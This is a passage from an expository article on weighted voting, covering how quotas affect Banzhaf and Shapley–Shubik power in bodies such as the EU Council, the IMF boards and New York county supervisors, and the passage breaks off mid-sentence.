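| Do all members have equal power at this quota? | Easy |
| Which of two given quotas gives it more power? | PP-complete |

These labels apply when the weights can be enormous. A problem is "easy" if some method solves it with work that grows modestly with the number of members and the number of digits in the weights. Computer scientists expect no such method to exist for coNP-hard or PP-complete problems. PP covers questions about whether at least half of the possible computations succeed, and it includes every problem in the better-known class NP.

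Zuckerman and colleagues give a quick test for whether some quota makes a member with weight w a dummy. With the other members sorted from lightest to heaviest, such a quota exists exactly when one of them weighs more than w plus the total weight of those before it. That heavier member's weight is one such quota. In the committee with nearly equal weights, the lightest member has 19 votes and the next has 20, so a quota of 20 makes the lightest member a dummy. No quota makes a 20-vote member a dummy.

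If no quota makes a member a dummy, a quota equal to the smallest weight in the body minimises that member's Banzhaf measure. The member then has only one swing, when everyone else votes no, and any member that is not a dummy has at least one swing. Zick and colleagues leave open whether there is a fast way to find the quota that minimises a member's Shapley–Shubik index.

There is a fast test for whether all members have equal power. If the quota is q, the lightest member has weight a, and the heaviest has weight b, then power is unequal exactly when, for some k, the k lightest of the other members weigh less than q − a in total and the k heaviest weigh at least q − b. In that case, some group of k others weighs at least q − b but less than q − a, so the heaviest member's vote would bring it to the quota and the lightest member's would not. Such a group must exist because swapping one member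 at a time turns the k lightest into the k heaviest, and no swap changes the total by more than b − a, which is too little to skip that range.

Deciding which of two quotas gives a member more power is hard because each quota can encode a different counting problem. Zuckerman and colleagues build a voting body that includes a member of weight 1. At each of two quotas, that member's number of swings equals the number of ways to choose numbers from a list that add up to a target, with a different list and target for each quota. Deciding which quota gives the member more power would therefore show which problem has more solutions. The comparison is equally hard when the quotas differ by only one vote.

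Deciding whether a change in membership can change someone's power is harder still. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) shows that this problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains PP, when members are added. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) proves the same for removing members, using the Banzhaf measure.

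Computational difficulty doesn't protect an ordinary council from a self-interested rule-maker. The hard cases need weights with more and more digits as members join, but most bodies have whole-number weights of moderate size. For such weights, we can quickly compute every member's power at every quota using the tables of coalition weights described earlier. Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that computational difficulty alone isn't adequate protection, and point out that a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in most cases.

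When the weights are too large for a table, sampling usually gives a good estimate. With 10,000 random orders of joining, the standard error of a Shapley–Shubik index is at most half a percentage point. Sampling can't reliably show which of two quotas gives a member more power when the difference is very small, but then the choice matters little to that member.

### Choosing a quota before the weights are known

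A company's founders often write its voting rules before anyone knows who will own the shares. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games*, by Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, approaches this problem by averaging power over every possible division of the votes, with all divisions equally likely. The expected share of the k-th largest of n members is then

(1/n) × [1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n].

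With three members, the expected shares are 61%, 28% and 11%. Working out how often each possible voting rule occurs gives the following averages, for quotas from just over one half up to unanimity:

| Quota | Average Banzhaf index: largest, second, third | Chance that the third is a dummy | Average power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| just over 50% | 83.3%, 8.3%, 8.3% | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 76.9%, 14.5%, 8.5% | 60% | 42.5% |
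| 66.7% | 70.0%, 23.3%, 6.7% | 67% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 54.5%, 37.7%, 7.7% | 72% | 27.5% |
| 90% | 43.6%, 39.4%, 16.9% | 48% | 20% |
| 100% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0% | 12.5% |

When the quota is just above one half, the largest member has far more power than its votes would suggest, because in three quarters of cases it holds a majority and is a dictator. Its average power falls steadily as the quota rises. At first, most of the power it loses goes to the second-largest member, whose average power peaks at a quota of about 87% and then declines slightly.

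The smallest member gains very little until the quota is high. Its average power rises to 8.9% at a quota of about 56%, falls to 5.6% at about 72%, and doesn't return to 8.9% until about 82%. Raising the quota from 60% to 75% to protect the smallest member would, on average, reduce its power, and would increase its chance of being a dummy from 60% to 75%.

No single quota makes average power equal to average vote share for all three members. The two are equal at a quota of about 74% for the largest member (61% of both), about 70% for the second (28%) and about 85% for the third (11%).

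Boratyn and colleagues also simulated bodies of six and nine members and found a similar pattern. The largest member's average Banzhaf index starts well above its average share of the votes and keeps falling as the quota rises. The second member loses the most at quotas near one half, then rises to a single peak. The averages of smaller members fluctuate mildly around their vote shares before all the averages converge on 1/n. Boratyn and colleagues conjecture that the average for the k-th largest member changes direction exactly k − 1 times between one half and unanimity. This holds for three members.

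Averaging makes these curves smooth, since different weights put the jumps at different quotas. For any particular set of weights, a member's index can still jump as the quota changes. At a quota of 80%, the third member of a three-member body has an average index of 7.7%, but its index for any given weights is zero, 20% or 33%.

The averages are more dependable for the power to act, which always falls as the quota rises. For n members, Boratyn and colleagues approximate the average by

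1 − Φ(√(2(n + 1)) × (q − ½)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With nine members, this gives about 23% at a two-thirds quota and 13% at 75%. With 20 members, it gives 14% and 5%. A designer can therefore estimate how much a higher quota will reduce the body's ability to act without knowing anyone's weight. The approximation is rougher for very small bodies. For three members at two thirds, it gives 32%, compared with the exact 37.5%.

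The choice of index matters more as the body grows. Filmus and colleagues analyse exponentially distributed weights, which, divided by their total, give the same random vote shares as the model of Boratyn and colleagues. In a large body, the expected Shapley–Shubik indices of the largest and smallest members stay close to their expected vote shares at nearly every quota. A founder who trusts that index can therefore choose the quota mainly for its effect on how easily proposals pass. A founder of a three-member body can't, because the largest member's average power falls from 83% to 33% by either index as the quota rises.

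Treating all divisions of the votes as equally likely suits a company whose ownership could be divided in any way. It is a poor model for a federation of similar-sized clubs, because it produces one large member and several tiny ones much more often than a group of similar members. The federation's designer should expect nearly equal weights and avoid quotas close to a multiple of the average weight. Common supermajorities are often such multiples: 60% for five members, 75% for four or eight, and two thirds for any number divisible by three. With six clubs holding 19, 20, 20, 20, 20 and 21 votes, a two-thirds quota puts the heaviest club's Shapley–Shubik index 20 percentage points above the lightest's, while a 65% quota gives all six equal power.

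## Measuring the imbalance and choosing a quota

A designer has to decide what distribution of power to aim for before judging how well a quota achieves it. A quota that gives all members equal power suits a federation of six similar clubs, but the largest shareholder of a company would probably not accept one.

Equal power is a natural target for a union of sovereign states, and requiring unanimity always achieves it. Power proportional to weight makes sense when the weights reflect money paid in or people represented. For a council of representatives, the square-root rule gives another target, on the assumption that citizens vote independently.

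The simplest way to score a quota against a target is to add up the gaps. If member i has power φᵢ and a target share tᵢ, the *total distance* is

D = Σ|φᵢ − tᵢ|.

Kurz used this distance, with the weights as the target, in the error limits described earlier. Half of D is the share of power that would have to move between voters to reach the target.

Suppose the members of the 4-2-1 committee represent regions with 4, 2 and 1 million people. The square-root target is then 45%, 32% and 23%. Using the Shapley–Shubik index, the total distances in percentage points are:

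| Quota | From equal power | From power proportional to weight | From the square-root target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| 2 or 6 | 67 | 43 | 45 |
| 3 or 5 | 67 | 24 | 43 |
| 4 | 133 | 86 | 109 |

A quota of 7, which requires unanimity, gives all voters exactly equal power and also comes closest to the square-root target. Quotas of 3 and 5 are best for making power proportional to weight.

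### Inequality scores and correlation

Some scores describe only how unequal the members are. The *Gini index*, best known as a measure of income inequality, adds up the gaps between all pairs of members. For shares of power that sum to 1, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |φᵢ − φⱼ| / 2n.

It is 0 if everyone has equal power and (n − 1)/n if there is a dictator. The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, which economists use for market concentration, adds up the squared shares:

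H = Σφᵢ².

Since H can't fall below 1/n, Petróczy and Csató rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

H* = (H − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

A third score, the *coefficient of variation*, is the standard deviation of the shares divided by their mean. Its square equals (n − 1)H*, so for a given body the coefficient ranks quotas in the same order as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

*Pearson's correlation coefficient* compares power with weight directly. It is 1 if the members' power plotted against their weights forms a rising straight line:

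r = Σ(wᵢ − w̄)(φᵢ − φ̄) / √[Σ(wᵢ − w̄)² × Σ(φᵢ − φ̄)²],

where w̄ and φ̄ are the averages.

| Quota | Shapley–Shubik index | Gini | H* | Correlation with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 or 6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.76 |
| 3 or 5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Weights | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1 |

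From quota 1 to quota 7, the Gini index of voting power is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. The weights have a Gini index of 2/7, so quotas 2, 3, 5 and 6 tie for the closest match. Petróczy and Csató point out that both inequality scores are the same at quotas 5 and 6 even though every member's power changes. This can happen because neither score depends on which member holds which share.

Correlation does depend on this, but its stranger defect is that it has the same value at a quota of 4, where the heaviest member is a dictator, as at 5, where the other members share a third of the power. This is because correlation measures only how closely weight and power fit a straight line, regardless of the line's slope or intercept.

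All these scores can also fail to show that a member has no power. In the Council of 1958, the actual quota of 12 made Luxembourg a dummy, and the correlation between votes and swings was 0.952. A quota of 13 would have given Luxembourg as much power as Belgium, and the correlation would have been 0.962. A designer who looked only at the correlation would see little reason to prefer either quota.

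### Choosing the quota by computer

In *Correlation and Inequality in Weighted Majority Voting Games*, Bhattacherjee and Sarkar (2019) propose using such scores to choose the quota. They keep the weights fixed and calculate each voter's power at each quota from 1% to 99%. The best quota is either the one with the highest correlation between power and weight, or the one that makes power about as unequal as the weights, measured by the Gini index or the coefficient of variation.

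An advantage of this method is that the weights keep their meaning. If a country's votes reflect its population or its financial contribution, the public can understand where they come from. Weights that an algorithm has adjusted to produce the right power are harder to explain.

They tried seven measures of power. Four are based on swings: the Banzhaf measure, the Banzhaf index and Coleman's powers to prevent and to initiate. The other three count only minimal winning coalitions, which would lose if any one member left. Holler's public good measure and index depend on how many of these coalitions a member belongs to. The Deegan–Packel measure does too, but gives less weight to larger coalitions.

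The four measures based on swings always produce the same correlation and inequality scores. At a given quota, each measure is the number of swings multiplied by a constant, and multiplying everyone's power by the same number changes neither kind of score. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar suggest that there may therefore be no essential difference between the Banzhaf and Coleman measures. But the scores leave out what Coleman wanted to measure, such as the collapse of Germany's power to initiate at high quotas in Leech and Machover's example.

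Their reason for omitting the Shapley–Shubik index is also weak. They say the index applies where the order of voting matters, which it doesn't at the IMF or in the EU. But counting voting orders is only one way to calculate the index. Straffin's model, in which voters share the same probability of voting yes, gives the same result without any order.

### The IMF and the EU's population test

The first application is to the Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where 24 directors cast votes for all the member countries. The director for the United States has 16.5% of the votes and the one with the fewest has 1.6%. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, while some others need 70% or 85%. The scores for the Banzhaf index are:

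| Quota | Correlation with weights | Gini | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.994 | 0.317 | 0.860 |
| 60% | 0.99999 | 0.288 | 0.696 |
| 70% | 0.961 | 0.238 | 0.471 |
| 85% | 0.763 | 0.158 | 0.279 |
| Weights | 1 | 0.285 | 0.690 |

The best quota is 60% by both the correlation and the coefficient of variation, and 61% by the Gini index. At 60%, the United States has 16.6% of the Banzhaf index and the director with the fewest votes has 1.6%, so power matches weight almost perfectly. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar recommend that the IMF seriously consider 60% if it changes its rules.

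A simple majority is better than its place in this ranking suggests. Its correlation is very high, at 0.994, although power is about 25% more unevenly spread than the votes, as measured by the coefficient of variation. Raising the quota to 60% would fix this, but the published Coleman figures imply that only 22.5% of coalitions would then win, compared with about half under a simple majority. The method does not penalize this drop. The 70% and 85% quotas are much further from proportional power, and both make power more equal than the votes.

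Holler's index gives the United States only 6.6% of the power at a quota of 60%. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar reject this index and the Deegan–Packel measure because both reflect the weights poorly. This reasoning is rather circular, since the point of measuring power is to find out whether it follows the weights.

The EU calculation covers the 28 members before Brexit and considers only the population test. All three scores are best at a quota of 66%, just above the actual 65%, but the difference is tiny. The correlation is 0.99983 at 66% and 0.99979 at 65%. It is above 0.998 at every whole percentage from 50 to 70, so this evidence supports the present threshold only slightly more than 55% or 60%.

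The formula in an earlier section, ½(1 + √Σw²), gives nearly the same two results, 62.4% for the IMF and 65.3% for the EU's populations. The search is a useful check for bodies where a few members have large weights, because the formula is less accurate there.

### The effect of the second condition

The EU's double majority also requires the support of 55% of the states, and about 80% of EU legislation passes under it, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. Petróczy and Csató object that Bhattacherjee and Sarkar arrived at 66% only because they ignored the requirement on states.

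That test changes the distribution considerably. Germany has 18.6% of the EU's population and 17.9% of the power by the Shapley–Shubik index, while Poland has 8.4% of the population and 6.8% of the power. Malta has 0.12% of the population but 0.83% of the power, about seven times as much. Twenty members have a larger share of the power than of the population, though together they have only a quarter of the people.

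The correlation between population and power under the full rule is nevertheless about 0.996, higher than for a simple majority at the IMF. The states test works roughly like adding the same amount of power to every country, which leaves a correlation unchanged. Correlation would therefore be a poor guide here, even with the second test included. The Gini index does show the difference, at about 0.61 for the populations and 0.51 for the power.

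Petróczy and Csató calculated the Shapley–Shubik index and the power to act for 300 rules, combining every population quota from 51% to 80% with every states quota from 11 to 20. They left out the four-state clause for blocking groups because it affects only 21 coalitions out of 134 million.

Under the current rule, 13.2% of coalitions can pass a proposal. No rule in the grid with a population quota above 68% or a states quota above 16 allows as large a share. About 35% of all coalitions contain at least 15 of the 27 states and 22% contain at least 16, but only 12.4% contain at least 17. A quota of 17 states therefore reduces the power to act below its current level even without a population test.

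The treaty text on EUR-Lex sets an even higher states quota, 72%, for decisions that don't start from a proposal by the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. This requires at least 20 states, and fewer than 1% of coalitions are that large.

### Who gains when the thresholds move

Large countries generally gain from a higher population quota and a lower states quota, and small countries gain from the reverse. Germany follows this pattern almost everywhere in the grid. Croatia and Malta do best with a low population quota and a high states quota.

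Neither change has much effect on the voting power of Romania or the Netherlands. Each has about 4% of the population, and an equal share for 27 members would be 3.7%. This is probably because the two tests pull their power towards almost the same figure, so it matters little which test is stricter.

Poland's power is less predictable. When 15 states are required, it rises as the population quota increases, levels off, rises again and then falls. Petróczy and Csató suggest that this happens because no other country is close to Poland in population. A coalition that loses a small country can usually replace it with a similar one, but the next largest country after Poland has only half as many people.

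Combining a high population quota with a requirement of only 11 or 12 states can make power more unequal than population, even though the states test is meant to limit the large countries' power.

One way to find an acceptable reform is to look at the country that would lose the largest fraction of its power. These five rules have the smallest such losses:

| Population quota | States quota | Power to act | Largest relative loss of power |
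|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (current) | 15 | 13.2% | none |
| 64% | 15 | 14.2% | 2.5% (Poland) |
| 61% | 14 | 20.8% | 2.0% (Spain) |
| 57% | 13 | 30.1% | 3.2% (Germany) |
| 67% | 16 | 8.8% | 3.2% (Romania) |
| 72% | 17 | 4.2% | 3.2% (Austria) |

Lowering both quotas together works because the lower population quota reduces the power of large countries, the lower states quota reduces that of small ones, and the two effects largely cancel out. With a population quota of 61% and a states quota of 14, the power to act would rise by more than half. Spain would lose the most, and its index would fall only from 9.15% to about 8.97%.

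The study's most useful result is that a body with two quotas can sometimes adjust them to change its power to act while keeping each member's share of power nearly constant. A body with a single quota can't change its power to act without risking a large shift in its members' shares. The rule with 13 states would go further, but it would let fewer than half of the member states pass a law, which may be harder to defend than its effect on the indices.

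Even when shares stay nearly constant, each country generally becomes less able to block proposals as they become easier to pass. A government that cares mainly about blocking could reasonably oppose the change even if its index went up.

Petróczy and Csató also find that no rule with a higher power to act than the present one would increase the power of a majority of countries that together have a majority of the population. Some changes would still attract more support than others. With 14 states required, a population quota of 63% would benefit 7 countries with 75% of the population, while 62% would benefit 12 countries with 79%.

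### The 60–60 proposal

In 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed requiring 60% of the states and 60% of the population. The proposal was part of a plan to use majority voting more widely, which the higher quota for states would make more attractive to small countries. Ehin (2025), in *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, argues that serious reform depends on the large states making such offers.

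The group didn't examine how its proposal would affect voting power. Petróczy and Csató found that it would help small countries a great deal and reduce the Gini index by more than 43%. But the 60% quota would require 17 of the 27 states, so the power to act would fall to 8.4% despite the lower population quota.

How bad this is depends on what the rule replaces. It would be a clear loss for laws that already pass by qualified majority. For decisions that now require unanimity, where any one of the 27 countries can block a proposal, it would make agreement far easier. The EU could also set different thresholds for the two kinds of decision, so it could make this improvement without accepting the loss.

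Eleven EU countries asked the EU to explore more majority voting in foreign policy, but the EU had not adopted the proposal by September 2026, according to *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes* (Nuttall, 2026). Extending majority voting itself requires unanimity.

### What enlargement would do

New members would change the distribution of power even if the percentages stayed the same. In *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025) consider a union of 33 members, with six Western Balkan countries added, and a union of 36 that also includes Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia.

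Admitting the six Balkan countries would add only 3.9% to the EU's population but raise the states quota from 15 to 19. Large countries would lose power, while the smallest existing members would gain some even though their share of the population would fall. Their gain is an example of the *new member paradox*, in which adding members increases an existing member's power.

Part of the small countries' gain probably comes from rounding. With 27 members, a 55% quota requires 15 states, or 55.6%. With 33 members it requires 19 states, or 57.6%, so the states test becomes stricter. With 36 members it requires 20 states, which is 55.6% again.

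In the union of 36, all 27 current members would have a smaller share of the power than they have today:

| Country | Shapley–Shubik index: 27 members | Shapley–Shubik index: 36 members | Banzhaf index: 27 members | Banzhaf index: 36 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.1% | 15.6% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| France | 13.6% | 11.8% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Italy | 11.5% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| Spain | 9.3% | 8.0% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
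| Poland | 6.6% | 6.1% | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| Ukraine | – | 6.8% | – | 5.4% |

Ukraine would rank fifth, ahead of Poland. This estimate uses a 2022 population of nearly 41 million, which is very uncertain because of the war. As an example of the smallest countries, Montenegro has about as many people as Malta. Its Shapley–Shubik index would be 0.87% in the union of 33, slightly above Malta's current 0.83%, but only 0.63% in the union of 36.

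The paper also says that Latvia would gain 2 percentage points by the Banzhaf index in the union of 33. This must be a mistake, because a gain that large would double Latvia's power, and the figures for countries of similar size imply a gain of about 0.02 points.

These estimates assume that each country votes separately. When Kovács and colleagues treat the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia as a bloc in today's EU, the bloc ranks above Germany by the Banzhaf index and below it by the Shapley–Shubik index. The two indices always give the same ranking under a single weighted rule, but their rankings can differ when a proposal has to pass two tests.

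### Imbalance against the power to act

The present EU rule looks quite different depending on the target and the index. The total distances below, in percentage points, come from the indices and population shares that Kovács and colleagues report for the 27 members:

| Target | Distance by the Shapley–Shubik index | Distance by the Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 81 | 54 |
| Power proportional to the square root of population | 35 | 15 |
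| Power proportional to population | 15 | 43 |

Petróczy and Csató compare the Shapley–Shubik index with population, arguing that people in the same country tend to share opinions. Supporters of the square-root rule compare the Banzhaf index with the square root of population, as *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008) does to look for better quotas for the double majority and the earlier Nice rules. Either comparison gives a distance of 15 points. Pairing the index from one with the target from the other more than doubles the distance, so the same assumption about how people vote should determine both the index and the target.

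Once the target and the index are settled, it is usually better to set a limit on the imbalance than to minimise it. The imbalance often changes little near the best quota, as it does for the EU's population test, and the last small improvement may require a quota at which far fewer proposals pass. A designer could first exclude quotas that create dummies or dictators, or that let two opposing groups both win, and then choose among the remaining quotas within the limit according to how easily the body should be able to act.

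A high power to act isn't always an advantage. Petróczy and Csató note that decisions may be less stable if many different coalitions can pass them. The power to act is also more useful for comparing two rules than for predicting how many proposals will pass under either. It predicts poorly because it assumes that members vote independently by coin flip. Ehin reports that fears of gridlock after ten countries joined the EU in 2004 proved unfounded, and that the Council adopted as large a share of its acts by consensus as before.

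Raising the quota for the IMF's ordinary decisions from 50% to 60% would match power more closely to votes, but it would also eliminate more than half of the winning coalitions. That tradeoff is probably not worthwhile for routine business, where delay is harmful and a wrong decision is easy to reverse. It might be worthwhile for decisions that are hard to undo.

No formula can set that exchange rate, but the calculations can still rule out some quotas. In the 4-2-1 committee, a quota of 5 has a higher power to act than a quota of 6 and is at least as close to all three targets, so there is little reason to choose 6. Choosing between 5 and 7 involves a trade-off, because a quota of 7 gives the members equal power but leaves only a third as many winning coalitions as a quota of 5.

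## High quotas, vetoes and changing the weights to compensate

The United States has 16.49% of the votes on the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where each of the 191 member countries has one governor. Some decisions need 85% of the votes, so they can't pass without American support. Yet *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) puts the American share of the Banzhaf index at only 2.91% under that quota, compared with 23.26% under a simple majority.

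Loans and most policy decisions need a simple majority, while major decisions need 70% or 85%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. Setting the charges on IMF loans takes 70%, for example, and changing members' financial contributions takes 85%. So does amending the IMF's charter, as Common Dreams (2009) noted. (The IMF calls the contributions "quotas", but here a quota is still the share of votes that a proposal needs.)

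| Country | Share of votes | Banzhaf index at 50% | Banzhaf index at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Japan, China (each) | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| France, United Kingdom (each) | 4.0% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| India | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Brazil | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

### Why a veto can be a small share of power

Coleman's power to prevent action is a member's swings divided by the number of winning coalitions, so the Banzhaf index can also be written as

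βᵢ = PPAᵢ / (PPA₁ + PPA₂ + … + PPAₙ),

where PPAᵢ is member i's power to prevent. For a veto member this power is 1, the highest possible value. An American index of 2.91% therefore means that all the members' blocking powers add up to about 34. The United States has a veto, but the other 190 members together have the equivalent of 33 more.

Many members nearly have a veto because a winning coalition can leave out at most 15% of the votes. Under coin-flip voting, almost every winning coalition barely reaches 85%, and a member with even a few percent of the votes is rarely left out. By the formula above, Brazil could stop about nine in ten of the proposals that would otherwise pass.

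Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, followed this process across quotas with the votes of 1999, when the United States had 17.55% and Japan 6.30%:

| Quota | Winning coalitions | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 76% | 17% |
| 60% | 22% | 98% | 28% | 41% |
| 70% | 3% | almost 100% | 3% | 79% |
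| 80% | 0.05% | almost 100% | 0.05% | 98% |
| 85% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% | 99.8% |

As the quota rises above 60%, American blocking power can grow only slightly, while Japan's more than doubles. The American share of the index must therefore fall.

At a quota of 80%, the United States would have had no veto in 1999, because the other members had 82.45% of the votes. The table still puts its power to prevent at almost 100%, because coin-flip voting almost never produces a coalition of nearly everyone else. By this measure, the United States gained practically nothing when the IMF raised the requirement from 80% to 85% in 1969. Leech explains that the change was meant to let the country keep its veto while contributing a smaller share of the money. A real veto matters most when all the other governments agree, and that happens far more often than coin-flip voting assumes.

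In 1943, the American plan for the IMF required four fifths of the votes for a few major decisions, and the United States expected to have about a third, enough for a veto. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that created the IMF, warned that the rule would limit American power to change things as much as it would increase American power to stop changes. Gold-producing countries, for example, might prevent the United States from revaluing the dollar against gold. Leech's figures support Keynes, and Leech recommends that the IMF decide everything by simple majority. That is good advice for a government with many proposals of its own, but a government that mostly wants to prevent unwelcome changes might reasonably keep the veto.

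How far the American share falls as the quota rises depends on the index. If all the other members are treated as small, the earlier formula for one large holder gives the United States a Shapley–Shubik index of about 20% at a simple majority and still about 18% at 85%. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) uses a third kind of index, which gives a result closer to Banzhaf's. It counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, on the theory that winners want to share a prize among as few as possible. On the Executive Board, which now has 25 directors, the power of the six leading countries converges once the quota passes 80%. But at a simple majority, this index gives 111 of the 188 countries in the study no power on the Board of Governors, so it isn't a good guide to influence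 over ordinary decisions.

For the Board of Governors, Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index at every quota from 50% to 87%. Power is closest to weight at 58%, where the United States has 16.94% of the index and 26% of coalitions win. A quota of 60% minimises the largest ratio between any member's power and weight. At that quota, the largest discrepancy is Djibouti's, whose power is 15% greater than its share of the votes. This is probably a rounding error, because Djibouti is the smallest member whose share, 0.035%, rounds up to 0.04%. The formula ½(1 + √Σw²) gives 61%, so all three methods give quotas between 58% and 61%, far below 85%.

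### Reweighting the IMF and the EU Council

If the quota has to stay high, a designer can try to change the weights instead. Leech's method starts with some set of weights, calculates the Banzhaf indices, and then adds weight to members whose power is below target and removes it from those above. Repeating this usually brings power very close to the target:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + λ(dᵢ − βᵢ),

where dᵢ is member i's target share of power and λ controls the size of each step. Leech took each member's existing share of the votes as its target, which for the United States was about 17.5%:

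| | Executive Board | Board of Governors |
|---|---|---|
| US Banzhaf index at 85% with actual weights | 6.45% | 3.57% |
| US weight needed at a 50% quota | 14.9% | 14.06% |
| US weight needed at an 85% quota | 67.45% | 69.78% |

Even with about 70% of the votes on the Board of Governors, the United States could not pass a proposal alone. The other members would hold 30.22%, and a proposal would need American consent plus another 15.22%, which is just over half of the other members' votes.

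The United States would gain no blocking power, because it already has a veto. Its share of the index would rise because the other members would lose their near-vetoes. Nearly a quarter of all coalitions could then win, compared with about one in 80,000 under the actual weights. The IMF could get the same rule without changing anyone's votes by requiring American consent and a simple majority of the rest, though the other members would probably not accept that wording.

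EU governments long kept the Council's quota at about 71% to protect the large countries, whose share of the votes was smaller than their share of the population. Leech (2001), in *Fair Reweighting of the Votes in the EU Council of Ministers*, objects, as Keynes did, that such a high quota also makes it harder for the large countries to pass their own proposals.

Leech and Machover used this method to study a 27-member Council, with targets proportional to the square root of each country's population. Germany, whose target was 9.54%, needed a weight of around 10% at quotas up to about 76%. At higher quotas, the weight it needed rose steadily towards 100%, while every other country's fell towards zero.

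| Quota | Winning coalitions | Germany's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 46.6% | 36% |
| 60% | 19.7% | 58% |
| 70% | 4.6% | 85% |
| 76% | 1.7% | 99% |
| 78% | 1.5% | 100% |
| 99% | 1.5% | 100% |

(The last column follows from their counts of swings and winning coalitions, rounded to whole percentages.)

When the weights are changed to compensate, raising the quota beyond 78% doesn't affect how easily proposals pass or how well any member can block them. With the fixed weights of the Nice Treaty, the power to act keeps falling as the quota rises, until only one coalition in 134 million can win.

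Leech and Machover describe the straight-line rise in Germany's weight as an open theoretical problem, but it has a simple explanation once Germany has a veto. The other countries can then block a proposal only if their no votes exceed 1 − q of the total. Raising the quota from 80% to 90% halves this threshold from 20% to 10%. If every other country's weight is also halved and Germany receives the votes they lose, the same groups can still block. In general, the other countries' combined weight must be proportional to 1 − q, so it falls in a straight line to zero as the quota approaches 100%.

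Germany's blocking power has already reached the maximum, so its share would fall below 9.54% if the other countries became better at blocking. Reweighting to hold that share constant therefore cancels the effect of every further increase in the quota.

Before that point, raising the quota has a drawback. Leech and Machover also calculated the *mean majority deficit*, the average number of citizens by which opponents of a decision outnumber its supporters, counting zero when the majority gets its way. It rises from about 1,700 people at a quota of 51% to 8,100 at 78%, then stays there. These numbers are tiny relative to the EU's population because citizens in the model vote by coin flip, so the increase is more informative than their size.

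### A veto for the town of Victor

In 16 New York counties, local representatives cast weighted votes on a Board of Supervisors. Unlike many councils, these counties can't ignore the difference between weight and power. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), a case about the weighted voting plans of Washington and Saratoga Counties, the New York Court of Appeals held that a representative's power must roughly correspond to the population they represent. It also required counties to support their plans with computer analyses.

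Counties responded quickly. The Livingston County Board of Supervisors adopted weighted votes in *Local Law No. 4 for 1968* (1968) to comply with the courts. The plan at issue in the New York Court of Appeals' *Franklin v. Krause* followed a computer analyst's review of more than 2,000 combinations.

Ontario County's board has 21 members, and some of its decisions need a supermajority. The county asked one of the researchers behind *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* to calculate four sets of weights, one for each quota in use. De Raaij and colleagues report these weights for the two largest towns:

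| Quota | Victor (14.1% of the population) | Farmington (12.6% of the population) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 13.2% | 12.1% |
| 3/5 | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| 2/3 | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| 3/4 | 26.6% | 11.6% |

At a three-quarters quota, anyone with more than 25% of the votes has a veto. Victor gets a veto even though its population is only slightly larger than Farmington's, while Farmington's weight goes down. In every row, each town's Banzhaf index almost exactly matches its share of the population.

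Like Germany, Victor has reached the 100% limit on blocking power, so the calculation keeps its share of power at 14.1% by making it harder for the other towns to block. A proposal needs Victor and about two thirds of the other votes. By a normal approximation, about 6% of coalitions can win, roughly twice as many as if weights were proportional to population. Even with proportional weights, Victor could have stopped about nine in ten passing proposals, so under coin-flip voting the veto is a smaller change than it seems.

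A resident of Farmington could still fairly object that Victor alone can block a measure that needs three quarters of the votes, while Farmington can't. An opinion in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* used the phrase "patently defective" to describe a plan that gave one populous town virtual power to veto legislation. A county that follows the court's standard for power at a high quota could therefore give one town the kind of veto that this opinion condemns.

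Victor is one of several such cases. When de Raaij and colleagues calculated weights for all 16 counties at a three-quarters quota, the largest town in seven of them received a veto despite having less than a quarter of the population. In some counties, the largest town's weight was more than twice its population share.

These weights come from a search that makes random adjustments, so the vetoes could have come from a poor search. De Raaij and colleagues checked this in Hamilton County, which has only nine towns, by calculating the best possible weights exactly. The exact solution gave the largest town, Indian Lake, even more weight than the search had. Indian Lake has 26.7% of the population, so its having a veto is less surprising.

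### Assuming that votes are close to the quota

De Raaij and colleagues attribute Victor's veto to the Banzhaf index's assumption that each town votes by coin flip. Coin flips rarely produce a yes vote near three quarters of the total weight, so at that quota the index compares the towns' chances of swinging the result in a very unusual set of votes.

Their *adaptive Banzhaf index* makes votes near the quota common by setting each member's probability of voting yes equal to the quota. Member i's chance of a swing is

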